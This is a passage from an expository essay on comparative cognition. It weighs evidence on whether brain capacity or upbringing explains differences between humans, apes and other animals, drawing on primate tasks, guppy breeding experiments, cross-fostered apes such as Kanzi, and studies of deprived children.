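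Dunbar and Shultz doubt that the inhibition tasks all measure the same ability. They reanalysed results from five such tasks that other researchers had given to seven primate species. The scores fell into two clusters, with A-not-B and waiting for a delayed reward in one, and three tasks that required reaching around obstacles in the other. Species with larger social groups and longer daily journeys scored higher on the first cluster. In a separate set of species, performance on the cylinder task was more closely related to diet. Dunbar and Shultz conclude that real self-control evolved to hold social groups together and that only monkeys and apes have it.

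The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Several of the correlations between tasks rest on only four to seven species, so even a fairly strong one of 0.66 was not statistically significant. The test of whether each group beat chance on A-not-B included only three bird species and one rodent, judging by its degrees of freedom. Crows can also pass after a little training, which makes it harder to argue that birds lack the ability altogether.

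Lemurs have smaller brains than most monkeys, and how well they do on tests depends on the task. Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler (2020), in *The lemur baseline*, tested three species on a set of tasks also used to compare apes with children. The lemurs did worse than monkeys and apes on physical problems but about as well on social ones. One of the three was the grey mouse lemur, whose brain weighs about 2 grams. The similar social scores suggest that brain size doesn't predict performance on every task, though the social tasks may have been too hard to separate the species. Dunbar and Shultz discuss another study, in which four lemur species all scored at or near chance on the A-not-B task, but two could reliably wait for a delayed reward.

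### The information capacity theory

Cantlon and Piantadosi use this kind of evidence to explain why people are so much more capable than other primates. They object to theories that credit human intelligence to one special ability, such as understanding other minds or building sentences inside sentences, which they call silver-bullet theories. Specialists tend to choose the ability they study, and they can't all be right. Tests of these abilities also require memory and attention, so an ape may fail one for lack of those. Cantlon and Piantadosi instead propose a general increase in information capacity. Cantlon told Carnegie Mellon University, in *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, that Darwin was right that we differ from other primates in degree, but that these differences in degree lead to differences in kind.

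The theory makes three predictions. The first is that other animals will have some success at every ability thought to be uniquely human. For instance, chimpanzees use around 20 types of tool, though they rarely use one tool to make another. Crows can learn to match a pair of identical objects with another identical pair, which requires comparing two relations.

A better example is the study of hierarchical sequences, because hierarchy is central to many theories of language. In the sequence A B b a, each capital belongs with its small letter, so one pair sits inside the other, like brackets within brackets. Researchers taught sequences of symbols to adults from an indigenous Amazonian group, American adults, American children and macaques. They could learn the training sequences either by matching the pairs from the inside out or by remembering the order of the symbols. With new combinations,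 all the human groups tended to match the pairs, while the macaques did so only after extra training. Children with better working memory were more likely to use the hierarchical strategy. Crows tested later did at least as well as the macaques.

These results are evidence against the view that only humans can learn hierarchical sequences at all. It is less clear why the macaques need more training. Either limited memory or a weaker inherited tendency to look for hierarchy would explain it.

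The second prediction is that species will differ on simple tasks that have nothing to do with language or society. In the oddity task, an animal sees three wooden objects, two of them alike, and finds food by tipping over the odd one. An animal choosing at random would be correct 33% of the time. The table shows how many trials each group needed to choose correctly 90% of the time.

| Learners | Trials to reach 90% correct |
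|---|---|
| Children aged 6 | 96 |
| Children aged 3–5 | 203 |
| Chimpanzees | 2,208 |
| Monkeys | 3,508 |
| Cats and raccoons | Still at chance after 4,800 |

The younger children needed 203 trials and the chimpanzees 2,208, so the children needed about an eleventh as many, not a fifth as Cantlon and Piantadosi write. The older children needed about a twenty-third as many as the chimpanzees.

The differences in memory are also large. People can learn more than 2,500 new pictures in a five-hour experiment. In a comparable experiment, baboons took three to five years to learn 3,500 to 5,000 pictures, and pigeons needed 700 sessions to learn 1,000. Memory for which pictures appeared in a short list fades about three times as fast in pigeons as in monkeys, and three times as fast in monkeys as in people.

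The pattern is similar for sequences. People took 30 trials to tell sequences apart with 90% accuracy, while macaques took 400. Baboons could reliably tap three or four locations in the right order, and people could manage up to six. Chimpanzees scored within the human range at remembering five numerals flashed on a screen, a task at which they have a reputation for beating people. With six numerals, they got 65% right against 80% for people, even though they had practised four times a week for a year, which at 50 trials a session is about 10,000 trials.

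The children in the oddity experiment had grown up with language and with adults who taught them things, while the chimpanzees had not. The two groups are in opposite corners of the two-by-two table of brain and upbringing, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference is due to the brain. Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that instruction explains part of the children's speed, and that words reduce the load on memory, since someone who knows the word "aunt" doesn't have to work through the family relations each time. A large part of the human advantage on memory tests could therefore come from culture.

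Comparisons among animals have less of this problem. Neither chimpanzees nor raccoons go to school, but chimpanzees learn the oddity rule and raccoons don't. This makes it very likely that inherited differences between species affect how fast they learn general rules. We can't infer from this how much of the difference between a chimpanzee and a six-year-old is inherited.

### Why ABAB needs four items

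The third prediction is that a small increase in capacity can make a new kind of rule learnable. Cantlon and Piantadosi's simplest example is the sequence ABAB, in which the pair AB occurs twice.

A learner that could hold only two items would see AB, in which nothing repeats. With room for three, it would see ABA, which could be the start of ABAB or a complete mirror pattern, the same forwards and backwards. With room for four, it could notice the repetition if the fourth item were B, because the pair AB would have occurred twice.

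A rule can also take less memory than the sequence it describes. Suppose each letter takes one unit of memory and the rule "repeat AB *n* times" takes four: one for the instruction, two for the letters and one for the number.

| Sequence | Cost of listing the letters | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| AB | 2 | 4 |
| ABAB | 4 | 4 |
| ABABAB | 6 | 4 |

A short sequence takes less memory to store as a list than as a rule, so even a perfect learner would do best to memorize it. At four letters the two take the same amount of memory, and beyond that the rule takes less. The rule can also be used to predict what comes next. The exact length at which the two are equal depends on how much memory each instruction is assumed to take. Cantlon and Piantadosi used a computer model with a larger set of operations, such as repeating, reversing and building lists, and compared the length of each sequence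 with that of the shortest program that would produce it. Rules became shorter than the data once the learner's memory could hold more than four or five items.

An animal can predict the sequence ABAB without noticing the pattern, by learning that B follows A and A follows B. To do this, it needs to remember only one item at a time. Testing whether it has learned the pattern requires new symbols. If it sees C, D and C, the old associations don't help, and it can predict D only if it remembers the earlier items and knows how they are related. Studies that reuse the training symbols may therefore overestimate what animals with small memories have learned.

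Cantlon and Piantadosi also appeal to the mathematics of computers. To check the rule "some number of As, followed by the same number of Bs", a machine has to count the As. A counter with two binary digits can count to three, which is enough for AAABBB but not for AAAABBBB. A third digit lets it count to seven. The counter has to grow with the sequence to check every length. According to a classic theorem, a computer whose memory grows more slowly than log(log(*n*)), where *n* is the length of the input, can recognise only the simplest class of patterns, which a machine with a fixed number of memory states can also handle. The rule about As and Bs is not in that class. Many other changes to an idealised computer, such as giving it a second tape to write on, don't increase the range of problems it can solve.

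This is a good demonstration that more memory can produce a difference in kind. It is a weaker argument about apes and people, because the theorem concerns how memory grows with the input, and every real brain has a fixed limit. People soon lose track of sentences within sentences, such as "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed". So the theorem doesn't establish a difference in kind between humans and chimpanzees. The ABAB example is more relevant because it concerns small, fixed amounts of memory.

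Children provide some evidence that real minds work this way. Between three and five, they start to understand that another person can believe something false. In one study, the ability to handle several relations at once, measured on problems unrelated to other minds, accounted for 80% of the age-related differences on false-belief tests. That fits the theory well, but children are also learning language at those ages. The timing is also a little uncertain, because Cantlon and Piantadosi suggest that children begin to grasp rules across four items between three and five, but also cite a scheme that puts relations of that complexity at age eleven.

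### Whether species share one general capacity

Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, reject the idea that species have different amounts of the same general capacity. In their view, an animal's thinking can't be separated from how it senses and moves, so it makes little sense to correct for differences in bodies and then compare what is left. They liken the search for the best measure of brain size to arguing over whether an engine's size or its number of cylinders better explains how it works.

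Some of their examples concern the same tests that supporters of general capacity rely on. Human babies also take the A-not-B test, and a baby who fails it may pass after an experimenter puts weights on its arms or stands it up. This suggests that the test measures more than what the baby remembers about the object. In another experiment, researchers showed sleight-of-hand tricks to three primate species. How well each species predicted the result depended on whether its thumb could press against its fingers.

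They make a similar argument about the brain. The first visual area of the cortex is about half as large in macaques as in humans, but the later visual areas are only 14% as large. These later areas also help with attention, working memory and numbers. An increase in what looks like general-purpose cortex may therefore be largely an increase in the visual system.

The criticism is strongest when the animals are very different. An octopus has most of its neurons in its arms, so its score on a test first designed for primates is hard to interpret. But chimpanzees and people have similar eyes and hands, and the oddity task only requires them to tip over a block, so it's hard to see how bodily differences could explain an elevenfold difference in the number of trials.

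Cantlon and Piantadosi also concede that specialization rules out a single definition of intelligence across species, and that a species' capacity may vary with the kind of information. The remaining dispute is whether a common factor affects performance across tasks among closely related species. The consistent rankings that Deaner and colleagues found in primates suggest that one does. The weak correlations between inhibition tasks suggest otherwise, though they come from very few species.

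A more basic difficulty is that nobody can directly measure an animal's information capacity. Researchers infer it from learning and memory tests, then use it to explain differences in learning and memory. Experiments that enlarge the brain within one species avoid this problem because they change the brain first and measure learning afterwards. They also compare animals with the same kind of body.

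### Guppies and mice with larger brains

Kotrschal and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial selection on relative brain size in the guppy*, bred three separate sets of guppies for large or small brains relative to their bodies. They couldn't weigh a living fish's brain, so they let pairs breed and then dissected the parents. In each set, they kept the offspring of the largest-brained parents for one line and the offspring of the smallest-brained parents for the other. After two generations, brains were about 9% larger in the large-brained lines than in the small-brained lines.

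The team then tested whether the fish could learn to use the number of symbols on a card, two or four, to find food. Large-brained females did better than small-brained ones. But large-brained males had 20% smaller guts, large-brained females had 8% smaller guts, and the large-brained lines had 19% fewer offspring. These drawbacks may be why guppies haven't all evolved larger brains.

Healy and Rowe (2013) doubted that the number test demonstrated better cognition. Fish with smaller guts may simply be hungrier and try harder to get food. *Brain size affects performance in a reversal-learning test* (Buechel and colleagues, 2018) makes this explanation less likely. Female guppies learned that one colour meant food, and then the researchers switched the colours. Large-brained fish were no better at learning the first rule but adapted better to the switch, whereas hunger should have helped with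 both.

Larger brains also helped female guppies survive in more natural conditions. In artificial streams with a predatory fish, large-brained females had 13.5% higher survival than small-brained females, but males had no such benefit. Marhounová and colleagues (2019) counted neurons in females from these lines and found that the larger brains contained more of them, at about the same density. So selecting guppies for larger brains also gave them more neurons, and at least some kinds of learning improved.

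This is probably the best evidence that a larger brain causes better learning, because all the fish had the same upbringing. But the result in guppies may not apply to people. Going from a chimpanzee's number of cortical neurons to a human's would take nearly eleven successive increases of 9%, and they might not all bring the same benefit. The experiments also didn't test whether animals with larger brains gain more from a better upbringing. Testing that would require raising both lines in both plain and enriched tanks.

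The mouse experiments use ARHGAP11B, a gene that may have contributed to the growth of the human brain. It arose after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, and it makes the cells that produce cortical neurons multiply more before birth. Cantlon and Piantadosi's theory depends on this kind of change, because they argue that the number of these cells and how long they produce neurons determine how many neurons a species has. *Expression of human-specific ARHGAP11B in mice* (Xing et al., 2021) describes mice bred to carry the gene. They had a larger neocortex and more neurons in its upper layers, and both differences lasted into adulthood.

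These mice also had more flexible memories, meaning they coped better when something they had learned changed. Guppies showed a similar benefit when a rule changed. But the mice were less anxious too. A calmer mouse may explore more and so discover sooner that the old rule no longer works, which wouldn't require extra processing capacity. A single gene can have several effects on a brain, so mice with ARHGAP11B are weaker evidence about brain size than guppies that researchers bred for size itself.

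## Apes compared with children, and apes raised by people

To separate the effects of brain and upbringing, researchers have compared apes with children too young for school and have raised apes in human homes.

### One set of tests for apes and two-year-olds

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre in Africa and Indonesia. The children had been talking for about a year but were several years away from reading and formal schooling.

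Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. The ten physical tasks involved space, quantities and causality, such as following a reward as cups changed places or working out from a rattle which cup held it. The six social tasks involved learning from a demonstration, communicating, and understanding what people were looking at or trying to do.

The team compared two hypotheses. If people simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should beat the apes by about as much on physical tasks as on social ones. The cultural intelligence hypothesis predicts that children of this age will be ahead only on the social tasks, because they haven't yet had time to use their social skills to learn much else. The table shows the percentage of correct responses.

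| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people have evolved special skills for learning from others and communicating with them. Children use these skills to pick up their group's knowledge, including its ways of counting and making things, so they eventually do better than apes on physical problems too. On this view, a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human abilities.

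The results fit that prediction well, but the averages depend heavily on two tasks. Social learning had a single task of three trials, but it made up a third of the social score and produced about two-thirds of the gap between children and chimpanzees. The physical tasks included one tool-use trial with a stick, in which 74% of the chimpanzees and 23% of the children succeeded. Without that trial, the children would lead by about 73% to 67% on the physical tasks. They did better than the chimpanzees on all three other causality tasks. Herrmann and colleagues accept that humans might specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

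Guessing may also have made the physical scores look more alike. Participants could succeed by guessing in 90% of the physical tasks but only 33% of the social ones. Suppose a reward is under one of two cups. A participant who knows the answer on 20% of trials and guesses on the rest will score 60% on average, while one who knows it on 60% of trials will score 80%, so a real difference of 40 points shrinks to 20. But guessing can't explain why the chimpanzees did better than the children at some physical tasks, such as following a reward as its location changed (70% against 57%).

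Greater information capacity could also explain the social results, since copying a demonstration requires it as well as social skill. But Herrmann and colleagues note that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks and better on social ones, presumably because we have bred them to live with us. This makes it harder to attribute all of the social scores to brain size.

### Sharing attention and goals

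Tomasello, who helped to design the battery, had already argued that human culture grew from a change in social understanding. *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (Moore, 2025) explains his reasoning. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about seven million years ago, but showed only typical ape abilities until about two million years ago. By about 250,000 years ago, the biological basis of the human mind was complete. Tomasello thought this was too little time for many new abilities to evolve separately, so he looked for one change that could have led to the others. He proposed the ability to understand others as having intentions and mental lives like one's own.

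That understanding makes joint attention possible. A father and his baby are jointly attending to a dog if they both look at it and each takes account of the other's looking. Babies begin to do this between nine and twelve months, and it should help them learn words, because a baby who hears "dog" has to know what the speaker is talking about. Chimpanzees can look at the same thing at the same time, but apparently don't coordinate their attention this way.

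Tomasello extends the idea to shared goals. When two people carry a table, each wants them to move it together, so if one stops, the other waits or asks what is wrong. In a 2006 experiment, Warneken, Chen and Tomasello had an adult suddenly stop taking part in a joint game. Toddlers often tried to get the adult to start again, but young chimpanzees did not. The comparison involved 32 children and only three chimpanzees.

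Children and chimpanzees also copy in different ways. Moore explains that a chimpanzee watching someone use a tool attends mainly to what the tool does, then works out its own technique. Children copy the movements themselves, even when they can't see the point of them. The chimpanzee's approach is sensible for cracking nuts but poor for learning a knot or a word, where the details matter.

In 1999 Tomasello still thought that apes didn't understand other minds, but later experiments contradicted this part of his account. They showed that chimpanzees and bonobos understand others' intentions and grasp mental states about as well as babies who can't yet talk. The proposed difference between apes and humans is now narrower. Apes may understand a good deal about others but be less inclined to share attention with them or learn from what they are looking at.

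### The children had homes and the apes did not

The children in the battery had grown up in human families, while the apes had grown up in captivity. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, argue that this makes it impossible to tell whether species or upbringing caused the difference. They examined nine influential comparisons of apes with children, including the battery. In all nine, the groups differed in where they took the tests, how much relevant experience they had, how researchers had recruited them and what procedure they followed. In eight, the groups' ages didn't overlap either, including the battery, which compared two-year-olds with apes aged 3 to 21.

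Small differences in procedure can have large effects. In one study, researchers placed toys less than two metres from one-year-olds and food six metres from apes. About half the children pointed from where they were, but none of the ten apes gestured before moving as close as they could. The researchers took this as evidence of a uniquely human ability. When Leavens and colleagues offered food to 166 chimpanzees at roughly the children's distances, about half the chimpanzees also signalled without moving closer.

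Herrmann and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. Their apes had lived in close contact with human carers and were bolder in the test setting than the children, and boldness didn't predict social scores. Discomfort should also have lowered the apes' scores on physical tasks as well as social ones. These are good replies to the idea that the apes were nervous, but they don't address practice. Children in human families constantly practise pointing, following someone's gaze and copying, and probably get much less practice at following food under moving cups. A difference in upbringing could therefore produce the same pattern of scores as an inherited social skill.

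Leavens and colleagues also argue that behaviour can never show which mental states caused it, and they compare invisible mental causes to demons. This seems to go too far, because the same reasoning would make it hard to infer memory or attention from behaviour. Their objection about upbringing doesn't depend on this argument.

Russell, Lyn and Schaeffer (2011), in *The Role of Socio-Communicative Rearing Environments*, tested physical and social cognition in apes raised in standard zoo or laboratory conditions and in apes raised by people in surroundings rich in communication. The second group did better overall, especially at communication, and scored much like the two-and-a-half-year-olds in earlier work. This supports the idea that a cultural environment builds social skills, and weakens the claim that children's higher scores must come from an inherited specialisation. Russell and colleagues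 used published scores for the children, so the comparison between species is still imperfect.

*The Impact of Environment on the Comprehension of Declarative Communication in Apes* (Lyn, Russell and Hopkins, 2010) reports a similar result for a single skill. The researchers hid food and signalled where it was. Two groups of apes from language-rich surroundings understood the signals better than a group with a standard upbringing, and bonobos did no better than chimpanzees.

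The kind of human contact matters too. *Emotional engagements predict and enhance social cognition in young chimpanzees* describes 49 infants in a research centre's nursery whose mothers couldn't care for them adequately. Thirty-two received standard care, with about 13 infants to each carer and an hour of contact a day. The other 17 had five hours of contact each weekday, with one or two infants to a carer, and their carers communicated with them in ways normal among chimpanzees. The paper reports that emotional engagement improved the infants' social cognition. Both groups had human carers, so being around people doesn't by itself explain the improvement.

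Upbringing doesn't always change apes' social scores. *Psychological Health of Orphan Bonobos and Chimpanzees in African Sanctuaries* compared 14 orphans with 14 apes raised by their mothers and found no difference on social tasks, though the mother-raised apes did better on physical ones. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a modest social difference.

### Gua, Viki, Washoe and Nim

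Cross-fostering is a more direct test, because it gives an ape much of a child's upbringing from an early age. In 1931, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising Gua, a seven-and-a-half-month-old chimpanzee, alongside their ten-month-old son Donald. For nine months they treated the two as similarly as they could and tested both regularly. At first Gua did better on many tests and responded to more spoken phrases, but Donald overtook her in language. Gua never learned to speak, but Leavens and colleagues note that she did learn to point to her nose when asked where it was, and to pictures of things that people named.

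In the late 1940s, Keith and Catherine Hayes tried harder to teach a chimpanzee to speak. They raised Viki from infancy and shaped her lips with their hands to help her form sounds. After years of training, she could say only about four rough words, including "mama" and "cup". Her play was more impressive. *Do Great Apes Use Iconic Gestures?* reports that at 18 months she pulled an imaginary toy along by an imaginary rope and pretended it had caught on the furniture.

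From 1966, Allen and Beatrix Gardner and their assistants used American Sign Language instead of speech around Washoe, a young chimpanzee. She learned about 130 signs in just over four years. The Gardners counted a sign only after three observers had independently seen her use it appropriately. In later vocabulary tests, the person reading her signs couldn't see the pictures she was naming, and so couldn't prompt her.

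Herbert Terrace then asked whether an ape could make sentences. His team taught 125 signs to a chimpanzee called Nim in under four years and recorded more than 19,000 of his sign combinations. A child's sentences get longer as the child learns more words, but the average length of Nim's combinations stayed below two signs. His longest combinations mostly repeated the same few signs. When Terrace studied the video recordings in 1979, he found that Nim had often copied what his teacher had just signed. He concluded that Nim had not learned to make sentences. However, Nim had dozens of teachers and took many of his lessons in a small, bare room, so his upbringing was not much like a child's.

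### Kanzi

Kanzi wasn't cross-fostered in the strict sense. *Bo-NO-bouba-kiki* reports that his adoptive mother, Matata, was a bonobo and that he grew up with other bonobos as well as people. He communicated by pointing to lexigrams, abstract symbols that each stand for an English word, on a board that eventually had 395. According to *Animals as Communication Partners*, he began using them without formal lessons, which makes him a better comparison with children than apes drilled by people.

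In 1993, Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues published a comparison of Kanzi at age eight with a two-year-old girl called Alia. Each heard 660 spoken requests, many of them too unusual to be carried out from habit, such as asking Kanzi to put the soap in the refrigerator. In many trials the speaker sat out of sight behind one-way glass, and the people in the room wore headphones so that they couldn't hear the request and give it away. Kanzi responded correctly to about 72% of the requests and Alia to about 66%.

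Kanzi must have understood more than separate words, because he could respond correctly to requests that used the same words in a different order. But he was much worse than Alia when asked for two things at once, and often brought only one. In a 2017 reanalysis, the linguist Robert Truswell took this as a sign that Kanzi didn't group words into phrases as people do. Limited memory might also explain it, though Kanzi managed other requests of similar length.

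Researchers continued to study Kanzi into his forties. In *Bo-NO-bouba-kiki*, he could match words with pictures but showed no sign of the human tendency to match made-up words such as "bouba" with rounded shapes and "kiki" with spiky ones. *Mental representation of the locations and identities of multiple hidden agents*, published in 2025, tested whether he could remember which person was hiding where. He learned to point to the person shown in a photograph, and did so even when that person was out of sight. The researchers had tried to train four other bonobos at the same centre, but gave up on two because they didn't point to people even when the people were in plain view. The other two had improved little by the end of the research trip. This shows how unusual Kanzi was as a research subject, but not that the others couldn't have learned, since three of them had only two or three training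 sessions and the fourth had 11.

Bastos and Krupenye's 2026 paper, *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, reports an experiment modelled on children's tea parties. According to Scientific American's *Do apes have an imagination?*, a researcher pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty, transparent cups, then pretended to empty one. When she asked where the juice was, Kanzi usually pointed to the other cup. The newsletter Capybara Dispatch gives his score as 34 out of 50, which someone guessing would match less than 1% of the time. Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend* reports that he also chose correctly on 68.9% of trials with a pretend grape. When he could choose between real and pretend juice, he took the real juice 77.8% of the time, so he probably didn't believe that the pretend cup was full.

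Daniel Povinelli, a sceptic about ape minds, told Scientific American that Kanzi might just have noticed which cup the researcher hadn't touched. The choice between real and pretend juice doesn't rule this out, because an ape can prefer a cup with juice in it without imagining anything. A test in which the researcher handled both cups but pretended to empty only one would be more convincing. Bastos told Science Friday that the experiments showed Kanzi following a person's pretence, and that she would have liked to find out whether he could host a tea party of his own.

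Kanzi died in March 2025, aged 44. Mongabay's *A bonobo named Kanzi could play pretend, challenging ideas about animal imaginations* (2026) reports that researchers hope to study similar questions in apes that were not raised as he was. Those studies would help show whether life with people gave Kanzi the ability to follow a pretence or only a way to answer questions about one.

### How far human upbringing took them

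Human upbringing changes how apes communicate. Leavens and colleagues know of no ape with such close human contact that didn't learn to point. According to *Learning from communication versus observation in great apes*, human-raised apes also pay more attention to people and sometimes copy actions without a reward. But they don't become better at everything. In Live Science's *Human Nature Rubs Off on Chimps*, the psychologist Sally Boysen says her human-raised chimpanzees would struggle to feed themselves in an African forest.

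Apes raised around speech have not learned to talk, and anatomy may be partly responsible. In the 1960s, Philip Lieberman argued that other primates can't make the full range of human vowels because of the shape of their throats and mouths. Fitch and colleagues challenged this in 2016 with X-ray measurements of a macaque, whose vocal tract could in principle produce enough sounds for speech. If they are right, the main obstacle is the brain's control of the voice. Either way, Viki's few spoken words are poor evidence of how well an ape can understand language. But Nim signed with his hands, so the anatomy of the throat can't explain why his combinations stayed so short.

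Unintentional cues from trainers are a problem mainly for the positive results. An ape that knows people well may respond to a glance or a change of posture, as the horse Clever Hans did when he seemed to be doing arithmetic. Washoe's and Kanzi's tests largely ruled this out, because Washoe's observer couldn't see the picture and Kanzi's companions couldn't hear the request. Cues are a more serious problem for stories about what an ape signed or did at home, where the person interpreting the behaviour usually knew what to expect.

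The small number of apes limits both kinds of result. A study of 48 great apes described in Neuroscience News' *Great Apes Shatter Human Models of Social Intelligence* found substantial differences between individuals, even within a species, so we can't infer from one gifted bonobo what bonobos are usually like. But one ape's success at a task is enough to show that an ape brain can do it. Kanzi wasn't the only ape to learn lexigrams this way. *A Cross-Species Study of Gesture and Its Role in Symbolic Development* describes a chimpanzee, Panpanzee, and a bonobo, Panbanisha, who grew up together and learned to communicate using lexigrams. An ape's failure is harder to interpret, because it might have succeeded with a better upbringing or a more patient teacher.

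In the two-by-two table of brain and upbringing, apes with a rich human upbringing should therefore score well above apes without one, at least in communication. But the children compared with these apes were only about two years old. Alia later spoke in full sentences, as nearly all children do, while Kanzi lived with people for another three decades and never did. Wobber (2014) notes that human and ape abilities are most alike in the first months of life and differ more later. The same kind of upbringing seems to take a child much further than an ape, so something inherited must matter a great deal. We can't tell from these studies whether it is general capacity, an interest in other people or something else.

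### Helpless babies

One inherited difference may be in the body. *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* (Kliesch, 2025) proposes that human babies become social learners because they can't get around alone. Chimpanzees walk at three to five months, children at eight to twelve. The delay has more to do with a baby's body than with its brain. Newborns make stepping movements that disappear at about three months, when their legs become too heavy, and return when their legs are in water.

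For most of the first year, a baby can see interesting things but can't go to them. If it reaches for a toy, an adult may hand the toy over, and after many such exchanges the reaching can turn into pointing. The baby learns that watching people's faces and hands helps it find out about the world and get things done, and it keeps the habit after it learns to walk. A young chimpanzee has less need to do this because it rides on its mother, sees roughly what she sees, and can soon go and look for itself.

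Babies' memories fit this account. At eight months, babies tend to remember what they saw together with another person better than conflicting information they saw alone. This bias disappears by twelve months, when many can move around on their own. In another experiment, Japanese macaques in chairs that restricted their movement gradually learned to use a rake to get food. Neither result is conclusive, because an inherited tendency to follow other people's attention could also fade at around twelve months, and the macaques were learning about a rake rather than people.

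Moore finds the proposal attractive because it doesn't require evolution to have produced a new mental ability in a short time. Apes already have attention, and slow physical development would be enough to retrain it. He supports this with an eye-tracking study in which an experimenter looked at one of two identical objects. When the experimenter first signalled an intention to communicate, chimpanzees spent longer examining both objects but didn't favour the one the experimenter was looking at. They seem to have realised that someone was telling them something, then tried to work out what it was from the scene instead of the person's eyes.

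If Kliesch is right, cross-fostering never gave an ape a fully human upbringing. Gua and Viki had human parents, but they could climb away from them at an age when a human baby has to wait for someone to pick it up. Their results may underestimate what an ape's brain could do. But the proposal still depends on babies having alert minds in slowly developing bodies, and no specific predictions follow from it about how children learn language, where the difference between people and human-raised apes is largest.

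Kliesch accepts that restricting an ape's movement throughout infancy to test the idea would be unethical, and suggests computer simulations instead. Moore would start by comparing what human and ape infants look at, and would include apes raised by people. Few such apes are left, and Leavens and colleagues report that many researchers now consider cross-fostering wrong because some of the apes suffered badly when it ended. Zoos still hand-raise infant apes temporarily when the infants' survival is at risk, so researchers could perhaps make some of these comparisons without taking more apes from their mothers.

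## Differences among people in care, language, schooling and brain volume

Apes that grew up in human homes learned more than other apes but much less than children. Studies of people who missed some of the usual care, language or teaching show how much a human brain can do without them.

### Care in early childhood

The most famous cases are weak evidence. In 1970, welfare workers in California found a 13-year-old girl, known as Genie, whose father had kept her tied up in a bedroom for most of her life and punished her for making noise. She later learned many words but never mastered grammar, which might mean that children must hear language early to learn it fully. But she had also been beaten and badly fed, and her father had decided when she was very young that she was intellectually disabled, which nobody can now check. Stories of feral children, who supposedly grew up alone or with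 animals, have the same problem, because parents may have abandoned some of them for being disabled.

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project avoided this problem by assigning children to different kinds of care at random. The researchers began with 136 children under 31 months old in Romanian institutions, having excluded those with genetic syndromes and certain other medical conditions. They drew numbers from a hat to choose which half would go to foster families, and the other half continued with their usual care. Bucharest had almost no foster care at the time, so the team recruited 56 families itself.

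The table shows the children's average scores on a scale where 100 is about average for their age. The scores at age three and a half come from a test of infant development, and the later ones from IQ tests.

| Age | Usual care | Foster care | Never in an institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3½ | 77.1 | 85.7 | 103.4 |
| 4½ | 73.3 | 81.0 | 109.3 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 73.5 | 94.8 |

The tests changed between ages, so comparisons across a row are more meaningful than comparisons down a column. Humphreys, King and colleagues (2022), in *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation*, found a 9-point advantage for foster care at age 18. Gains from early help often fade, but these were still present nearly 14 years after the trial ended. Fox, Almas and colleagues, in *The Effects of Severe Psychosocial Deprivation and Foster Care Intervention*, had also found a benefit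 at age eight, even though many children no longer lived where the researchers had first placed them.

Those moves probably make the effect look smaller than it was. By age four and a half, only 20 of the 68 children assigned to usual care were still in an institution. The researchers compared the children by their original groups anyway, because only those groups were random.

Children who joined a foster family earlier tended to do better. At 18, IQ was about 0.8 points lower for each month of delay, though this result was only borderline significant and the age of placement wasn't random. The quality of care also seemed to matter, and Humphreys and colleagues estimate that it accounted for about half the benefit of fostering. Height, weight and head size did not explain the benefit, which makes better food a less likely cause. However, *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?*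 warns that children can catch up fully in height without recovering in other ways.

At 18, people who had ever lived in an institution scored 26 points below those who never had. Institutional care may not explain the whole difference, because the institutionalized children also weighed less at birth. The 9-point difference is better evidence because it comes from the random assignment, and it shows that upbringing can cause a lasting difference in measured intelligence. But even the children who stayed in institutions heard speech and lived among people, so the trial can't show what a human brain would do without any culture.

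Adoption studies test smaller differences in upbringing. *Family environment and the malleability of cognitive ability* (Kendler, Turkheimer and colleagues, 2015) compared brothers from 436 Swedish families in which the biological parents had raised at least one son and adoptive parents had raised another. At 18 to 20, the adopted brothers scored 4.4 IQ points higher. They scored 7.6 points higher when the adoptive parents were much better educated than the biological ones, and 3.8 points lower when the adoptive parents were much less educated. This pattern would be hard to explain if agencies had simply chosen the brightest babies for adoption.

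A larger Swedish study found a similar benefit in families where a biological parent had a history of mental illness, suicidal behaviour or crime. Liao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Home environment conditions during childhood and psychosocial outcomes across three generations*, report that adopted men averaged 4.5 on the army's nine-point intelligence scale, while their brothers raised at home averaged 3.8. One standard deviation on that scale is two points, so the difference is about five IQ points. Most Swedish homes provided food, speech and schooling, which may be why these gains are modest. In an older French study, 32 children adopted by upper-middle-class families scored 16 IQ points higher on average than 20 siblings who stayed with their poor mothers.

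### Growing up without a language

Deaf children whose families don't sign are better evidence about language than Genie, because many have affectionate families and no other disability. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* describes deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a spoken or signed language. They communicate with their own gestures, called homesign, and get on well with familiar and unfamiliar people.

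Other deaf Nicaraguans created a new language together. *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)* reports that a school in Managua had 25 deaf pupils in 1974 and 251 by 1983. The first pupils arrived with their own homesigns and developed a shared way of signing. Children who came later learned from them and made the language richer. The two groups had the same kind of brain and attended the same school but learned different versions of the language.

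In 2009, Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas compared the two groups on a false-belief task. Participants saw a picture story, such as one in which someone moves a toy while its owner is away, and chose the picture that showed what the owner would do next. To choose correctly, they had to realise that the owner was mistaken about where the toy was. Hearing children usually pass such tasks by about age five, but many of the older signers failed them as adults. They also used few signs for thinking and knowing. The younger signers used more of these signs and did better on the task.

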